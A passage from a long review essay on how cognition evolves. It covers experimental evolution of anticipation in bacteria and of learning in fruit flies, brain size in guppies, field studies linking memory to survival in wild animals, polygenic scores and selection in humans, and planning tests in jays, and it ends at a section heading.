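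Mitchell and colleagues also grew *E. coli* repeatedly in lactose without maltose afterwards, and the strains lost the anticipatory response. Roemhild and Schulenburg take this as a sign that anticipation has a drawback. Making proteins uses energy and materials, so a cell that doesn't prepare for maltose should grow faster where maltose never comes.

That is plausible, but the loss alone doesn't prove it. The link between warmth and low oxygen that Deans described also disappeared in the laboratory, after repeated heat shocks with plenty of oxygen. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* concludes only that the unneeded response was either neutral or costly. If it was neutral, a mutation that broke it could spread only by luck. That takes a very long time in a large population, so a fast loss suggests a cost. But a mutation that helped the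 bacteria in their new conditions might have broken the link as a side effect.

In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) took seven nutrients whose distribution along the intestine is known and predicted which genes each one would switch on or off if the bacteria anticipate what comes next. About two-thirds of these predictions were right. They expected galactose, which is plentiful well before maltose, to switch on the maltose genes, but it shuts them down.

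To find out why, Rai and colleagues caused random mutations with a chemical, screened 455 colonies and found mutants in which galactose did switch on the maltose genes. Evolution could therefore have produced the link. But when three of these mutants competed directly with their parent strain, they were 12 to 20% less fit, whether maltose arrived with galactose or an hour later. Rai and colleagues conclude that switching on the maltose genes early does more harm than good in this case. They may have overestimated the harm, because some of the mutants' lower fitness may have had nothing to do with maltose. The chemical causes mutations all over the genome, and two of the three mutants had changes in *crp*, a gene that affects the activity of many others.

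### Evolving a new prediction

These experiments began with links that already existed, or that the experimenters made by mutation. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, tried to make selection produce a new one. They first modelled when this should happen. Let T be the amount of a protein that helps the cell once the later signal arrives, and let R₁ and R₂ be the amounts of the transcription factors that the earlier and later signals activate. Then

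$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{b_1R_1}{R_1+K_1}+\frac{b_2R_2}{R_2+K_2}-k_dT$$

Here b₁ and b₂ are the maximum rates at which each factor can drive production, K₁ and K₂ are the amounts of each factor needed to reach half those rates, and k_d is the rate at which the protein breaks down or is diluted as cells divide. In a cell that does not anticipate, b₁ is zero. As T grows, the protein's benefit levels off, while the burden of making it keeps rising in proportion to T.

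The cell's best strategy depends on how long the protein lasts. If the protein is very stable, the cell should make it in response to the earlier signal alone, because it will still be there when needed. If the protein breaks down quickly, early production is wasted and the cell should wait for the second signal. For lifetimes in between, the cell should respond to both signals. This middle range widens as the protein becomes more valuable, so Mahilkar and colleagues expected anticipation to evolve most readily if the second signal was a serious threat.

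They therefore paired a harmless sugar, rhamnose, with paraquat, a poison that causes oxidative damage. No direct regulatory link between the two was known in *E. coli*. Three populations spent 12 hours in rhamnose and then 12 hours in paraquat, repeating this cycle for about 850 generations. Since the bacteria went through six or seven generations in each 12-hour period, they met the sequence more than 60 times. Three control populations lived with rhamnose only and three with paraquat only.

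Mahilkar and colleagues then grew samples with or without rhamnose before moving them to paraquat. Cells from the alternating populations grew faster in the poison if they had just been exposed to rhamnose. Control populations gained no such advantage, so neither adaptation to the sugar nor to the poison explains the effect. The effect was absent after 300 generations, present in two of the three alternating populations by 600, and stronger by 850.

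Three populations is a small sample, and the growth data are noisy. The loosest significance level marked in the results is p < 0.15, compared with the usual 0.05. The gene measurements are more convincing. Rhamnose partly switched on *soxS*, a central gene in the defence against oxidative damage, in all three alternating populations but not in the ancestor or any of the control populations.

Researchers do not know how rhamnose came to switch on *soxS*. None of the alternating populations had mutations in the genes that normally regulate the responses to rhamnose or to oxidative damage. Each population had a different set of mutations, several in genes that influence many others, so they probably evolved a similar response in different ways.

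No individual bacterium learned anything in this experiment. Like the squirrel in its first autumn, a newly divided cell turns on its defences when first exposed to rhamnose, even though it has never encountered paraquat. If paraquat stopped following rhamnose, the cell would still respond in the same way. The population could lose the response only if mutants that lacked it left more descendants. The Weizmann Institute announced Mitchell and colleagues' result under the title *It Pays to Plan Ahead*, but the bacteria in both experiments had only anticipatory responses.

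### Flies that learn where to lay eggs

Selection can also improve an animal's ability to form associations for itself. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment in which fruit flies had to learn where to lay their eggs. The flies came from a stock of about 2,000 caught in Basel. In each generation, 150 adults from each of eight populations spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of fruit jelly, one orange and one pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. Mery then put in fresh dishes without quinine, and replaced them again three hours later. The next generation came from 250 eggs laid in the last three hours on the flavour that had not been bitter.

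A fly that remembered which fruit had tasted bad could leave more descendants. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so a fixed preference for orange or pineapple would be right only half the time, whereas experience was always reliable. Stephens's account predicts that selection favours learning in those conditions. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

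Mery did not test individual flies or choose the best learners, so a fly could also leave more descendants by laying more eggs on both fruits. A fly with a better memory might have left fewer descendants if that memory reduced her total number of eggs. Learning could spread only if its benefits outweighed its disadvantages for the flies in the cage.

At the start, the flies showed no detectable memory of the bitter fruit. From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. Mery estimates that by generation 23 their learning would have given them a 15% advantage in long-run fitness under the experiment's conditions. The published results cover 51 generations, and most of the improvement came within the first 20. An insecticide accident at generation 27 killed one selected and one control population and shrank others, and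 improvement was slower afterwards.

Mery found no sign that the selected flies did better because they were better at tasting quinine or telling the fruits apart. All the flies avoided quinine almost completely from the first generation, and selected and control flies responded alike to weaker and weaker fruit juice. The selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. One 45-minute session with bitter jelly was enough to change where they laid their eggs, while control flies needed three to five sessions. After seven sessions both groups did equally well. When both had learned the association equally well, the selected flies still showed it three hours later, but the controls had lost it within two.

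The improvement also carried over to other fruits. When Mery replaced orange and pineapple with apple and tomato, which none of the populations had encountered during the experiment, the selected flies still learned which one to avoid and the controls did not. In unpublished tests, the selected flies also did better when sugar was the reward. This generality is modest, because all of these tasks involve linking a smell or taste with something good or bad.

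Direct selection on learning can work even faster. *Nasonia* wasps lay eggs in the pupae of other insects. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, females found these pupae on a yellow or blue background, and a day later were given a choice between the two colours. The experimenters bred only from those that walked towards the colour where they had found pupae. All four selected lines learned significantly better within ten generations. However, the experiment does not test whether the benefits of learning outweigh its drawbacks, because any wasp that passed the test was eligible to breed.

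### What better learning costs a fly

To find out whether selection had a drawback, Mery compared larvae from the selected and control populations at generation 37. He put ten eggs from one of these populations in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, whose white eyes made the survivors easy to tell apart. The selected larvae competed as well as the controls when they had plenty of yeast (125 mg), but less well when he cut it to 50 or 25 mg.

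These flies had not been through the learning task, so the disadvantage seems to come from having the ability, whether or not a fly uses it. Mery also crossed the selected populations with one another, which should have reversed most damage from inbreeding, but the disadvantage remained. It could still come from harmful genes that happened to sit next to the ones that improved learning. Mery considers that unlikely because the original population was large and had interbred freely.

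Using the ability to learn may also reduce egg-laying. Mery kept flies for 24 days on limited food and made some of them learn every day, changing which fruit was bitter each time. Flies from the selected populations that had to learn gradually came to lay fewer eggs than flies from the same populations that did not. The daily task had no such effect on flies from the control populations. Among the selected populations, those that still learned well near the end had the largest drop in egg-laying.

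This evidence is weaker than that from the larvae. The correlation was very strong, at −0.93 over the last six days, but it rests on five populations, only two of which had a clear decline in egg-laying. Because the task involved quinine, the selected flies might also have become more sensitive to its harmful effects, although Mery doubted this because of earlier tests.

In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from populations selected for better learning also had lifespans about 15% shorter than controls. They then tested flies from other populations selected for long life, which learned almost 40% less well than their controls when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Either result alone might be an accident of which genes lay close together in one stock of flies, but such an accident is less likely to explain both results.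 In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki adds that flies selected to tolerate poor food as larvae also learned less well.

The theoretical models treated the disadvantage of learning as a single number, k, but in flies it depends on the surroundings. Larvae from the selected populations showed no detectable disadvantage when food was plentiful. The same improvement in learning could therefore spread in an orchard full of rotting fruit but disappear in one with less food.

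### When instinct is not good enough

The simple comparison between learning and instinct predicts that selection will favour instinct if the same fruit is best in every generation. Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested that prediction in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*. They bred some fly populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. In each group, half the populations encountered quinine in the other fruit beforehand, so they could learn to avoid that fruit. The rest had no such cue and could improve only by evolving a stronger inborn preference.

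By generation 46, flies from the populations with the cue had evolved better learning, even though the favoured fruit had never changed. The theory compared learning with an innate response that always produces the best action, but the real flies had no such response. At the start they laid 58% of their eggs on orange, and after almost 50 generations no population was close to laying all of its eggs on the favoured fruit. Learning could therefore keep improving the flies' choices as long as their innate preference was imperfect.

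Mery and Kawecki also found that, in flies from the same stock, the opportunity to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. Some theorists had argued that learning should slow the evolution of instinct, because an animal that learns the right behaviour gains little from being born with it. Others had expected learning to speed it up.

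It is unclear why flies selected to avoid bitter orange learned much more readily to avoid bitter pineapple, the reverse of what their ancestors had needed to learn. The insecticide accident also killed 14 of the 39 populations in this experiment, so the later comparisons are based on only four to seven populations per regime.

A variable environment does not guarantee more flexible animals. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept flies for 11 generations at a constant temperature, in a regular daily cycle, or in a cycle whose steps they shuffled every week. They then raised flies from all three regimes in the same conditions for two generations, so that any remaining differences would be genetic. Flies from the regular cycle survived better, while those from the shuffled cycle laid fewer eggs. The study did not measure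 learning, but its results count against a general rule that variation selects for flexibility.

### Learning the cue that has been reliable

Animals learn some things more easily than others. Rats readily learn to avoid a sweet drink if it makes them ill, but not if it comes with an electric shock to the feet. Dunlap and Stephens tested whether selection can produce such biases, described as prepared learning in the flag model. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), they gave fruit flies two cues to the location of bitter quinine, colour and smell, and controlled how reliable each was. Only smell was a good guide in some populations, and only colour in others.

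After 40 generations, the flies' learning had changed to match the reliability of each cue. Where smell had been reliable and colour had not, they had become better at linking quinine with a smell and worse at linking it with a colour. *Origins of Knowledge* cites this as evidence that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species learns.

Selection reduced the flies' response to experience that would have misled their ancestors. If it had simply made them better learners, they should have improved with both cues, or at least got no worse with the unreliable one. Mery's flies could use their better learning on new fruits, but smell and taste had always been reliable guides for their ancestors. An ability can therefore carry over to new examples of the same kind of problem while becoming narrower in other respects.

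### Guppies with bigger brains

In the fly experiments, selection acted on the results of learning, and the flies' brains could change in any way that helped. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) instead selected guppies, which are small tropical fish, for brain size and then tested what the fish could do. Nobody can weigh a living guppy's brain, so the researchers let pairs breed first and weighed the parents' brains afterwards. They then bred from the offspring of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their body size.

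Within two generations, fish bred for large brains had brains about 9% bigger than those of fish bred for small brains. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to find food, but large-brained males were not. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and 19% fewer young in their first brood.

Sue Healy and Candy Rowe, who study animal cognition, published a critique with "doubts over the evidence that large brains lead to better cognition" in its title. The evidence at the time was a single test in which only one sex had shown a difference. A fish can also do better on a food test because it is hungrier or less afraid of the apparatus. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the task was cognitive and that the large-brained fish had done better at it.

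Later studies of the same lines give some support to both positions. In 2014, Kotrschal and colleagues reported that large-brained guppies explored an unfamiliar tank more and released less of a stress hormone when confined, and that the large-brained females were bolder. Differences in temperament could therefore explain part of any difference in test scores. But in a later experiment, large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was access to females. In 2018, Buechel and colleagues found that large- and small-brained females learned equally well which of two colours led to food, but that the large-brained females adjusted better when the colours were switched. Boldness alone does not easily explain this result, because a bolder or hungrier fish should have had an advantage before the switch as well.

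In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard and colleagues (2020) switched the rewarded colour ten times for 96 guppies. An animal that works out that the colour keeps changing can stay with one colour while it yields food and change after the first failure. Brain size predicted how well the fish learned and remembered, but the large-brained fish were no better at finding an efficient strategy like this one. Such a strategy would be closer to general intelligence than faster learning of each new colour, because it carries over from one problem to the next.

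A larger brain may help female guppies survive predators. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal and colleagues put large- and small-brained guppies together in six artificial streams with pike cichlids, which eat guppies in the wild. Over five months, large-brained females had a 13.5% higher survival rate than small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to males. The large-brained males were more colourful, and the researchers suggest that this made them easier for the predators to see, cancelling any benefit of the larger brain.

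It is unclear from these figures whether a larger brain raises a guppy's fitness overall. The 19% reduction was measured in the first brood of fish living without predators, while the survival advantage was measured in females living with predators. Where predators are rare, the loss of offspring could easily outweigh the survival advantage.

### Why wild flies are not quicker learners

Mery's flies began to improve within 15 generations, in populations of about 150. Few useful new mutations could have appeared in so few flies in that time, so the wild flies in Basel must already have carried most of the genetic variants that made their descendants learn faster. Natural selection had not spread those variants through the wild population. Kawecki suggests that trade-offs with other traits could be one reason. Another could be that better learning seldom makes much difference in nature. In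 Mery's cage, one fruit was bitter in the morning, and the next generation always came from eggs laid on the other fruit in the afternoon. A wild fly may have many more places to lay her eggs and much less reliable experience to guide her.

The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the experimenters decided how beneficial learning would be. None of them selected for general ability, either. The flies faced the same kind of problem in every generation, and experimenters chose which guppies to breed by brain size rather than ability. A direct test would be to select animals for many generations on a changing series of unrelated problems, then give their descendants a problem unlike any their ancestors had faced.

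## Selection on cognition measured in living populations

In the breeding experiments, researchers decided how much learning would help. To find out how much it helps in nature, biologists test wild animals one at a time, usually on a puzzle or memory task rewarded with food. They then follow the same animals for months or years to see whether those with higher scores are more likely to survive or raise more young. As with the guppies, hunger and boldness can affect the scores, so researchers try to allow for motivation, for example by including body condition in their statistical analysis.

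### From better survival to evolution

Even if animals with better memories leave more descendants, the next generation will have better memories only if it inherits some of the difference. Animal breeders use a simple equation for this, known as the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

S is the selection differential, the average score of the animals that become parents minus the average of the whole population before selection. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. R is the response, the change in the average score from one generation to the next.

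Suppose the birds in a wood remember, on average, 10 of 20 hiding places, and those that survive the winter and breed remember 12, so S is 2. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation should remember 10.6 places on average. If heritability is zero, the average will stay at 10, no matter how many forgetful birds die each winter. Survivors could have better memories even if none of the difference in memory was genetic, because birds that were well fed as chicks might grow up with both better memories and stronger bodies.

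The equation also assumes that the trait itself affects fitness. If animals survive because they are well fed, and memory is only correlated with being well fed, the equation will predict an evolutionary change in memory that doesn't happen, even if memory is partly heritable.

Biologists have rarely measured the heritability of cognition in the wild. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* (Vámos, McCallum and Shaw, 2025) describes the few existing results as mixed. According to Sol and colleagues, spatial memory is highly heritable in mountain chickadees, but researchers have found no significant heritable variation in learning in Australian magpies or in the toutouwai, a New Zealand robin. Noisy tests lead to underestimates of heritability. If relatives grow up in similar places or learn from each other, researchers will overestimate it unless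 they separate these effects from genetic ones, for instance by swapping young between nests.

### What 211 comparisons found

Madden and colleagues reviewed studies that used this method in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (2025). They found 45 studies of 26 species, with 211 relationships between a cognitive score and some measure of survival or reproduction. Of these relationships, 153 were in birds. The relationship was not statistically significant in 149 cases (71%). Of the other 62, better performers had higher fitness in 48 and lower fitness in 14.

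Chance alone would not produce so many positive results. At the usual 5% threshold, 211 tests of non-existent effects would give about ten significant results, split evenly between the two directions. But journals have tended to reject studies that find no effect, so the published record probably contains too many positive results. The sample sizes also suggest this. Madden and colleagues found that significant results became rarer as samples grew, even though a real effect is easier to detect in a large sample.

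About 70% of the significant links between cognition and fitness applied only to one sex or age group, or depended on another factor, such as body mass. Researchers may have searched their data until some subgroup gave a result, and none of the teams had registered its analysis in advance. Alternatively, cognition may really affect fitness only in particular circumstances. Selection on cognition would then be patchy, and its long-term direction would be hard to predict.

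Cognition may have had an effect even in studies that found no significant result. Madden and colleagues counted significant results instead of combining effect sizes, because they doubted that a formal meta-analysis would give robust conclusions. They did not check whether each study was large enough to detect a modest benefit.

Cognition was linked to survival more often than to reproduction. After allowing for other differences between studies, the reviewers estimated a 43% chance of a significant result for survival and 9% for reproduction. This is probably in part because no study measured an animal's total contribution to later generations. The best counted the young that reached independence in a single year, which may be a poor guide to lifetime success in a species that breeds for many years.

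According to the review's abstract, general cognitive measures were more likely than specific ones to be linked with fitness. The results support this less strongly than the wording suggests. Madden and colleagues sorted the measures into three levels: specific abilities, such as short-term spatial memory; broad ones, such as problem-solving; and general scores that combine several tests. The only clear difference was between broad measures, which had a 34% chance of a significant result, and specific measures, which had about a 9% chance. (The paper prints 0.91 for specific measures, which must be a slip, since the interval beside it runs from 0.02 to 0.25.) Only 17 of the 211 relationships involved a general score, too few to show a clear difference from either of the other levels.

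Even the result for broad measures may partly reflect persistence, strength or boldness, which could help an animal both open a puzzle box and survive.

### Chickadees that remember where the food is

The best evidence that selection acts on a mental ability in the wild comes from mountain chickadees, small songbirds that hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and depend on them through the winter. In *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024) tested 227 of these birds where they lived. They hung up arrays of eight seed feeders, and each bird wore a leg tag that opened the door of only one feeder in an array. A bird's score was the average number of wrong feeders it visited before the right one. A bird that searched at random would average 3.5.

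A bird got one seed on each visit to the array, however many mistakes it made, and good performers did not visit more often than poor ones. Better learners therefore did not get more food from the test.

The birds lived for 2.1 years on average. The statistical model predicts 3.1 years for those with the best spatial memory and 1.2 for those with the worst. The link between memory and lifespan remained when Welklin and colleagues left out birds that died in their first winter, when selection is strongest. Many birds took their first test as adults, which could have distorted the result if birds improve with age. But the team had already found that individuals did no better in their second year than in their first.

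After four days, the researchers moved each bird's food to a different feeder and counted mistakes again. Biologists often use this task, called reversal learning, to measure flexibility. Scores on it were not significantly linked to lifespan or to scores on the first task. This result makes it less likely that the long-lived birds were simply healthier or keener to feed, since that should have improved both scores. It also goes against the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis, which holds that flexible animals live longer because they cope better with unpredictable conditions. Chickadees seem to cope by storing food that they can find again, which makes their winters more predictable.

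Mountain chickadees lay about seven eggs once a year, so two more years of life could mean 14 more eggs. Welklin and colleagues call these eggs extra offspring but did not count how many would survive to breed. Other research on the species found that females invest more in breeding when their mate has better spatial memory. *Male chickadees with better spatial cognition sire more extra-pair young* reports that such males also father more chicks in other pairs' nests, though it has no data on whether those chicks remember or survive better.

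Vladimir Pravosudov's research programme, which produced these results, has run for almost 30 years and has also studied inheritance. Chickadees from places with harsher winters have better spatial memory than those from milder places, and more neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory. Nestlings from different populations of food-hoarding chickadees still differed when researchers raised them in the same conditions, so the differences are probably genetic. Together with the high heritability within populations, the programme's results provide evidence on both terms of the breeder's equation, heritability and the strength of selection. However, the ability under selection is specialised, and the programme's test of flexibility found no benefit.

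### General scores in mice and magpies

In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) directly compared a general score with specific abilities. They tested 143 mice in a South African semi-desert and followed them through the dry season, when food is short. They recorded how long each mouse watched a moving spot of laser light and whether it could pull lids off food wells. In other tasks, it had to push through a door to get back to its nest, learn which of two doors was open, relearn this when the open door was switched, and go round a transparent barrier to reach food.

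Scores on the different tasks did not correlate significantly. The factor that best summarised them explained 20.4% of the variation, below the 30% that researchers usually require before they call such a factor g. It had no detectable relationship with survival (p = 0.52). This is weak evidence against selection on general ability, because the factor mostly reflected how many lids a mouse had opened and so was a poor measure of general ability.

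Some of the separate tasks did predict survival. Mice that did better on the escape-door or barrier task lived longer, as did males that relearned the doors more accurately, but mice that opened more lids died sooner. Rochais and colleagues conclude that selection acts on specific abilities, but their evidence is fragile. The four p-values lie between 0.033 and 0.045, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The barrier result comes from only 31 mice. In the escape-door task, all but 13 of the 135 mice got the best possible score, so the result depends on how long those 13 lived. Rochais and colleagues did not measure heritability either.

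Australian magpies with a higher general score across a set of tests had higher reproductive success. But this is one of the species in which researchers found no significant heritable variation in learning. If h² is close to zero, this advantage would have little or no effect on the next generation's abilities.

Sol and colleagues argue that most such studies are too small and too short to measure selection properly. They typically last two or three years, so they can miss a drought or a hard winter that comes once a decade and kills most of the slow learners. They also tend to measure only one part of fitness, and a loss in another part may cancel any gain. Female great tits that solved a problem laid larger clutches than those that failed, but they deserted their nests more often, leaving little or no overall selection on problem-solving. Male toutouwai with better spatial memory raised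 more young per nesting attempt, but not more over the whole season.

A link between cognition and survival can be hard to explain even after it is found. In one study, pheasant chicks that were slower to relearn a task after a switch survived better in the wild. Sol and colleagues suggest that strong first associations may keep young pheasants alive, and that such associations are harder to undo.

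They also point out that an essential ability may not correlate with fitness. If every bird in a population can find its food stores, the ability gives none of them an advantage, although all would starve without it. Past selection may have removed the variation that a field study needs. The many null results are evidence against strong, widespread selection for cleverer animals at present, but they are much weaker evidence about how animals acquired their abilities.

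### Genes, schooling and family size

In humans, geneticists can look for selection on inherited differences directly. They begin with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of a very large number of people and estimates, for each of many common variants, how much a trait differs on average with each copy a person carries. Adding up these estimates gives a polygenic score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

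Here x_i is the number of copies of variant i that a person has (0, 1 or 2), and β_i is the estimated difference per copy. If each copy of a variant is associated with one extra week of schooling, having two copies adds two weeks to a person's score. The estimates are correlations, so a variant can contribute to the score without affecting the brain.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated such a score for Icelanders from 620,000 positions in the genome, using estimates from 278,948 people in other studies. It explained 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' years of education. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men 0.054 fewer. These higher-scoring women also had their first child about seven months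 later.

The timing of births accounts for most of the effect. The women's scores no longer predict how many children they had if children born to mothers aged 21 or younger are excluded. Later births also lengthen generations, so a lineage grows more slowly even if family size stays the same. Taking both effects into account, Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores were more likely to survive the period covered by the records, but most of the deaths were among people born before 1940, who were too old for survival to add many children.

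Over those 80 years, the decline totals 0.08 standard deviations. Because the score explains so little of the variation, this would correspond to roughly three weeks less schooling per person. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so the true figure could be several times higher. Meanwhile, the education system changed far more than the genes did. Kari Stefansson, one of the study's leaders, noted in a statement quoted by ZME Science that education levels had been rising for decades.

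The pattern in Britain is similar. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) examined 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people and found that scores predicting higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. The effect was concentrated among poorer people and younger parents. It reversed among older parents, and also when the researchers controlled for age at first birth. They explain this with an economic theory of fertility. People who can earn more can afford more children, but they also lose more income when they take time off to raise them, and either effect may be stronger.

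Schooling and the genetic score can relate differently to fertility. In Iceland, men with higher scores had fewer children, but men who had spent longer in education did not. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on years of education ran in opposite directions in men and women, as several studies had found in the Nordic countries. Such selection depends on when people leave school, marry and start families, all of which can change within a generation or two.

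### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Over a much longer period, the scores moved in the opposite direction. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. The team, led by Ali Akbari and David Reich, released a first version in 2024.

Migration makes such data difficult to interpret, because a variant can become more common in a region without any selection if a group with more copies of it moves in. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely all the individuals were related and used this to predict how common each variant should be in each population. They then tested whether knowing when a person had lived improved the prediction. A variant whose frequency kept rising or falling by more than relatedness could explain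 was probably under selection.

They then applied the same approach to polygenic scores. Over ten thousand years, the score that today predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the change happened more than about 2,000 years ago. It came from small shifts in many variants, and the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the trends were no longer statistically significant. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports a rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but no change in a score related to language.

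The recent decline in Iceland is much faster than the earlier rise. At 0.010 standard deviations per decade, it would undo the ancient increase in the schooling score in a little over 600 years. The comparison is rough because the two teams built their scores from different data, and nothing suggests that the present rate will last for centuries.

### Ancestry, family and the meaning of a score

Errors in the correction for ancestry are a serious risk in this kind of research. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the difference in height between northern and southern Europe to different amounts of steppe ancestry, not to selection. Akbari and colleagues checked their method on height. Before they corrected for ancestry, the height score seemed to have changed over time (p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹), but after the correction the trend was no longer significant.

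They also recalculated the trend in the schooling score with estimates from East Asian studies, and the trend was still there. East Asia's migration history is separate from Europe's, so an error in the European correction should not appear in both sets of estimates.

Family background can also mislead, because parents provide a home as well as genes, and their own genes influence what that home is like. A variant might therefore be associated with longer schooling because parents who carry it read to their children more. Studies that compare members of the same family can separate the two effects. Akbari and colleagues still found a rise in the schooling score when they used estimates from such studies, but the evidence was much weaker (p-values between 0.015 and 0.029), partly because the family samples were small.

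If selection raised these scores, it is unclear which trait it acted on. The scores predict intelligence test results, household income and years of schooling, but the Neolithic had no intelligence tests or household incomes, and most people then could not have gone to school. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in variants that predict brain volume. The schooling score has a cognitive part and a part that reflects other traits, and the two showed similar trends. Many of the variants associated with longer schooling are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection could have acted on metabolism or health and changed the cognitive scores as a by-product.

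The same variants may also have had different effects in the past. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide, reveal or reverse a gene's effect, so an estimate from one society at one time may not hold in another. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* describes a possible example, in which genetic differences seemed to matter somewhat more for the schooling of Hungarians who graduated after the fall of Communism, but the study was too small to confirm this.

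The results from Akbari and colleagues do not support claims that some populations are innately more intelligent than others. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), a newsletter from Anthropology.net, describes how advocates of such claims have begun to cite polygenic scores and ancient DNA. Akbari and colleagues tracked changes over time within one part of the world and did not measure whether the same changes happened elsewhere. A difference in average scores between two populations would not show a difference in ability, because it can come from their separate histories of migration and chance, or from differences in how well the estimates apply to each.

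## Experiments on whether animals plan ahead

A chickadee that hides seeds in autumn can eat them in winter whether or not it imagined winter when it hid them. Studies of survival therefore can't show whether an animal plans. Psychologists test for planning by giving animals problems in which planning should lead to one choice and simpler processes to another.

### What a test has to rule out

Much preparation is instinctive. When an egg rolls out of her nest, a greylag goose stretches her neck over it and pulls it back with her bill. In *Instinct vs. Insight*, the psychologists Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley point out that she completes the movement even if an experimenter removes the egg partway through, and that she will also retrieve a cube. A good test of planning therefore uses a problem the species doesn't meet in the wild, or one that no inherited rule would solve.

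Reward history is harder to exclude because nearly every experiment begins by training the animal to use the object it will later have to choose. The animal may then choose that object because it has led to food before, without considering what will happen next.

An animal may also prepare for the future because of what it wants now. A thirsty ape that saves a tool for reaching juice tomorrow may be acting on today's thirst. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed in 1985, is that animals other than humans can't prepare for a need they don't have at the time. Zentall (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in animals?* that results from jays, apes and ravens contradict it. But most of those experiments didn't test it, because the animals probably wanted the reward when they made their choice.

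Many of the experiments follow a design that Wolfgang Köhler suggested in the 1920s. One room contains a reward, another contains the means of getting it, and the animal can't enter both at once. According to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), Köhler had watched chimpanzees prepare for goals they could see, and thought it would be a greater achievement to prepare for one out of sight. Psychologists now call such a task a spoon test, after an Estonian story in which a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon, so she takes one to bed the next night.

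### Jays that store food for the morning

California scrub-jays hide food and recover it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested whether eight of them would store food where they could expect to go hungry. On six consecutive days, each bird spent the early morning in one of two compartments. One always had food, while the other had none for the first two hours. On the sixth evening, the jays could hide food in both compartments for the first time. They put about 16 items in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast and about 5 in the other. In a second experiment, the compartments offered different foods at breakfast, and the jays preferred to store each food in the compartment that had not offered it.

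Rewards for earlier hiding can't explain this result, because the birds had never hidden food in those compartments before. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) discusses another explanation, which the psychologist Sara Shettleworth had suggested. Jays may tend to spread each food evenly, and so store it wherever they have found less of it in the past. This would protect them from thieves that raid only one kind of food. A jay would need to remember what it had found in each place to do this, but could do it without thinking about what it would eat the next morning.

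Experiments on related species have not reproduced the scrub-jay result. Martin and colleagues reported in 2021 that Canada jays, tested with a similar procedure, hid more food in the place where food was usually available. Neither planning nor a habit of spreading food evenly would lead to that choice.

Amodio, Clayton and colleagues designed a test in which the two explanations made opposite predictions. Over nine days, Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird might find peanuts in the first compartment on day 1, macadamias on day 4 and peanuts again on day 7. If the pattern continued, it would find macadamias there on day 10. A planning jay should therefore store peanuts there, whereas a jay that spreads food evenly should store macadamias, because it has found them there less often.

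The jays neither planned ahead nor spread their food evenly. A model in which they ignored what each compartment had offered when choosing where to store food had a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for planning and 0.00001 for even spreading. A simpler version of the experiment, with one food that was either present or absent, also supported neither explanation.

This is weak evidence against planning. Only six birds took the first test, and one of them hid nothing while another hid a single item. The birds also had to follow two overlapping cycles, which may have been too difficult. But the result makes the original eight scrub-jays weaker evidence that jays in general plan for breakfast.

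### Storing food they don't currently want

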